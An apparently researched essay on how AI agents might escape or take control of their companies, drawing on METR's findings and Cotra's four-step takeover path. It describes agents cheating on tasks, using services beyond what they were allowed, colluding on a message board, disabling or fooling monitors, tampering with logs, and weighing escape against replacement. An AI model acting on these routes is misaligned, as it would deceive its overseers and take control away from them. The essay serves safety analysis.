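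Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI imagine an AI that leaves much earlier. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which develops aims nobody intended. Sable copies its weights to machines where Galvanic cannot watch or retrain it, then obtains money and human helpers. It later releases an engineered disease, and people give AI more and more computing power in the hope of finding treatments. Sable therefore gains much of its power from compute that people choose to provide, even though it has left its company. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and don't claim that events would follow this course.

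These scenarios are useful for working out an AI's incentives, but they are not evidence of how often an AI would take each route. They all assume that the AI has stable long-term goals and plans better than the people around it, and much of the dispute is about whether that would be true.

Whether an AI would leave its company or take it over also depends on how close the leading companies are in capability. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) rejects the AI 2027 scenario's assumption that one company is months ahead of the rest, and predicts worse security and more rogue agents than the scenario does. If several companies are nearly level, control of one is worth less, because a rival's model could soon overtake that company's. An AI would then have more reason to look for allies outside.

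### What agents could do inside four companies

In early 2026, METR examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report.

The most plausible motive METR found was to get more compute for a task. Agents usually have a limited compute budget, and more would help them finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. Opus reasoned that the scorer would look only at the result, so it searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per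 cent of attempts.

Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. This matters because an agent that seeks extra chips only to finish a task has no obvious reason to stay hidden in the company or run outside it once the task is done.

METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude, to study what opportunities one would have. Agents there often had the permissions of the employee they worked for, and the monitoring system missed some ways of starting cloud jobs. Rein could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. The gaps were big enough to run roughly one copy of a frontier model unmonitored, according to 80,000 Hours, and Anthropic has been closing them as it learns of them. Rein was the first outsider to test any of the companies in this way, so the others may have similar gaps.

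Rein had an advantage that a model would lack, because his notes were private, whereas monitors can read much of a model's reasoning. METR concluded that monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had read his notes. Rein expected the company to catch a rogue model within days, or at most weeks, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything important.

The threat was limited most by the models' own abilities. They could take about as much compute as the employee they worked for could, set up agents on it and hide this from a casual glance. But they made obvious mistakes when they tried to avoid monitors, such as disguising a command in a way that drew attention to it. Rein listed 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

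METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The models' poor judgement would also be a handicap outside the company. In one experiment, Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs. Four short runs are weak evidence, but an escaped model would need money to rent chips from the start, while an agent inside the company gets them for free.

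### Cotra's path from a few hidden agents to control of a company

The attack on Hugging Face came two months after the METR report. Cotra had helped lead both METR's study of the four companies and the investigation of the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her conclusion that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her path to takeover has four steps and runs through the AI company itself.

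1. Agents set up a covert deployment on the company's computers. It might begin with 100 to 10,000 agents that no human launched, with monitoring turned off.
2. They compromise the systems meant to find them. They might alter logs, or plant text that misleads the AI models investigators use to read those logs.
3. They capture later models. They could send a new model instructions for joining the group, or tamper with its training data so that it favours the group from the start.
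4. As the company hands more work to these models, the group comes to control its operations and the development of AI there. If governments and armies depend on the same models by then, it might also be able to seize power outside the company.

Cotra predicted in late August 2026 that frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She gave no date for the later steps, though some readers thought she was forecasting a complete takeover by then. Being capable of a deployment also doesn't mean that agents will start one. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she added that agents might already be capable of it and that a dramatic improvement in security could prove her forecast wrong.

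A hidden deployment would have been useful to the July agents, which worked within fixed budgets and had to find volunteers for risky experiments. Cotra argues that if they had been able to start new agents, they could have created a group with no fixed budget whose only job was to help them cheat. As far as the investigators could tell, the July agents lacked the permissions to start new agents during the week the investigation covered.

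Something slightly like the third step happened on 19 July. Agents based on a different OpenAI model found the earlier agents' messages and managed to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions, which the earlier agents had tried and failed to do. So a second model can continue a scheme that the first one started, even if nobody recruits it. But these agents were taking the same test and had the same reason to cheat. A new model with other work to do would be harder to win over and might report the attempt.

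Stealth is the most obvious obstacle. METR found in the spring that agents were bad at it, and the agents that gained administrator access on 19 July were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff stopped them the same day. Cotra thinks this weakness may have depended on the situation. If the paper they had read about their test had described human checks instead of an automated scorer, they might have tried equally hard to deceive people, for instance by watching staff Slack messages to see whether anybody had noticed them. That is a reasonable guess, but it is less clear that they would have succeeded, since the models METR studied made blunders even when trying to hide.

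A hidden group of agents would also need some reason to outlast the task that created it. Cotra's answer is a kind of evolution, in which groups change over time and those that keep themselves going remain. This seems to be the weakest part of her path, because such selection needs many groups that survive long enough to change, and nobody has reported even one that kept running after its work was over.

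Other critics blame the company's carelessness. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence rather than of a super-capable AI going rogue, ABC News reported. If he is right, ordinary care could delay the first step considerably. But METR's conclusion about minimal deployments applied to all four companies it studied, and they all want their agents to have broad permissions because such agents get more done.

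The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, went further than Cotra. In a passage that Platformer quotes, he wrote that the public evidence could not rule out a lasting hidden deployment at OpenAI after 12 July, or even a theft of the weights. He doubted that either had happened, because the damage would have been obvious by now. The lack of obvious damage is a good reason to doubt that a reckless group of agents is at large, but it is weak evidence against a patient group, which would avoid causing visible damage.

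Outsiders might not hear about a failed takeover attempt inside a company. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a LessWrong essay, argues that it was lucky the agents hacked Hugging Face, because otherwise nobody outside OpenAI would have learned of the failures inside it. OpenAI's staff found the break-in to its systems, but no law required the company to publish as much detail as it did. A company would hold most of the evidence of an internal takeover, whereas an escaped AI would also leave evidence with cloud providers, banks and victims.

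The speed of AI progress would also matter. If companies train a stronger model every few weeks, a hidden group could gain strength before anybody looked closely. Slower progress would give people more chances to find the group, but Cotra doubts they necessarily would, because its traces would be buried in the output of agents that constantly make odd mistakes.

### Companies that hand themselves over

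A model could also end up running its company without hiding anything. By one count based on OpenAI's figures, agents accounted for more than three-quarters of the research time at the company by September 2026, up from about half in June. These shares are rough because an agent's working day isn't directly comparable with a person's, but the agents' share clearly rose.

Some AI safety writers distinguish three ways an AI could end up in control of its company. In an unintended takeover, the model seizes control against the wishes of people at the company, as in Cotra's path. In an implicit handover, the managers keep their titles and attend meetings, but the model writes their plans and messages, and they approve its work without really checking it. In an explicit handover, the board appoints the model as chief executive, and the staff retire and live off their shares.

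The rest of the world might notice little at first. Technicians would still be paid to look after the data centre, and customers would get the same service. The biggest change would be who could halt the company. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within days. If a model did most of the employees' work, it would have that power instead of them, and could refuse to work until the company met its terms.

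Governments would have less power over such a company too. They can prosecute an executive who breaks the law, but that achieves little if the executive only approves the model's decisions. A regulator that wanted the company to stop a line of research might find that nobody there could stop it.

None of this requires the model to disobey. People might hand over the company because the model is better at the work, and it might go on honouring contracts and paying investors. But they could be wrong about what it will do later, once they can no longer replace it. A company that could go back to last year's model and carry on more slowly would still be in control, but one that would collapse within a week of doing so might not be, even if everyone there believed they were in charge.

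An AI in this position would have little reason to escape. It would already have the chips, the money and a legal identity for signing contracts, which would be the hardest things for an escaped model to get.

### Whether training could prevent both

An AI has no reason to leave its company or take it over if training has taught it to accept its operators' limits. It would need to stop when it reached a boundary and tell somebody, even if going further would help it finish the job, but it could do this without having perfect values.

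No company can train its models on every situation they will meet, so it matters a lot whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. The good behaviour carried over even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped.

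Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A company that trains away each kind of misbehaviour as it finds it could therefore have a model that does well on familiar tests but behaves no better elsewhere. The more encouraging result is also limited, because a short fictional dilemma puts much less pressure on a model than days of work on an impossible task.

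Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has been more pessimistic. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments from May, which suggest that some kinds of training carry over well, because Lindsey was describing how such efforts usually turn out. Platformer reports that Ethan Perez, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that no lab has a robust solution.

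So far, training seems to have produced models that often break rules to complete a task but don't pursue power for its own sake. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested in a recent cybersecurity study tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Platformer. Models like these wouldn't plan to leave their company or take it over, but they could begin to do either by accident if an agent took extra machines to finish a task and other agents found uses for those machines.

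Good behaviour on average may also not be enough when agents can influence each other. In July, agents on a shared message board recruited each other for the attack, and hardly any considered telling a human. If a company's agents are all copies of the same model, a situation that makes one more likely to misbehave may affect most of them the same way.

Cotra thinks companies should remove training tasks that reward cheating, rather than just punish the cheating they catch. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of cheating attempts and the company deletes those from the training data. The remaining 10 per cent still earn rewards, so the model learns to cheat in ways that monitors miss. For the same reason, she wants companies to keep the systems that detect misbehaviour separate from those that assign rewards. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that such measures would be better than current practice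 but would not be enough.

If they did work, only companies that neglected them would face escape or internal takeover. This evidence cannot settle whether a far more capable model would also accept limits, because nobody has trained one.

### What would make an AI prefer to leave

The clearest reason for an AI to leave its company would be a threat of replacement. An AI that wanted as much compute as possible would tolerate a much greater threat before leaving than one that wanted only to survive. Suppose an AI expects to have 1,000 times as much compute inside its company as outside, and has a 10 per cent chance of escaping successfully. If it cares only about how much compute it controls, it should leave only if its chance of surviving inside falls below 1 in 10,000. If it cares only about continuing to run somewhere, it should leave once that chance falls below 10 per cent.

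Companies already replace their models every few months. If the threat of replacement were enough to make a model try to escape, there should be some sign of it by now, at least clumsy attempts. METR found that agents had not taken extreme steps to gain lasting power, which suggests that present models either have no preference against being replaced or don't act on it.

Losing access could have a similar effect. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and a government order then ends all its work at the company, so it would lose nothing there by leaving. Tighter security could also make staying less attractive, since hidden copies would be easier to find. But a company that watches its machines that closely would probably guard the weights closely too.

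A foreign government or criminal group that wanted the model could give it the compute it would otherwise have to steal. Such an offer would matter at least as much as a threat from inside the company. Officials in *AI 2027* worry that an escaped AI might ally itself with a foreign adversary in return for protection.

Copies of open-weight models already run on thousands of computers that the maker doesn't control, so the question of leaving hardly arises. A copy might still escape from whoever is running it, but it would have no special access to a leading company's chips or next model. Patel worries that such copies could spread through poorly guarded computers and become as hard to get rid of as mosquitoes in Florida. Cotra considers them much less dangerous than frontier models, which by then will be far more capable.

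An AI might also combine the routes. Cotra suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents inside a company, even if they could not take their own weights, could set up an open-weight model on outside machines with instructions to help them. The agents would keep the company's compute and gain helpers that the company could not switch off, though those helpers would be weaker and might not stay loyal.
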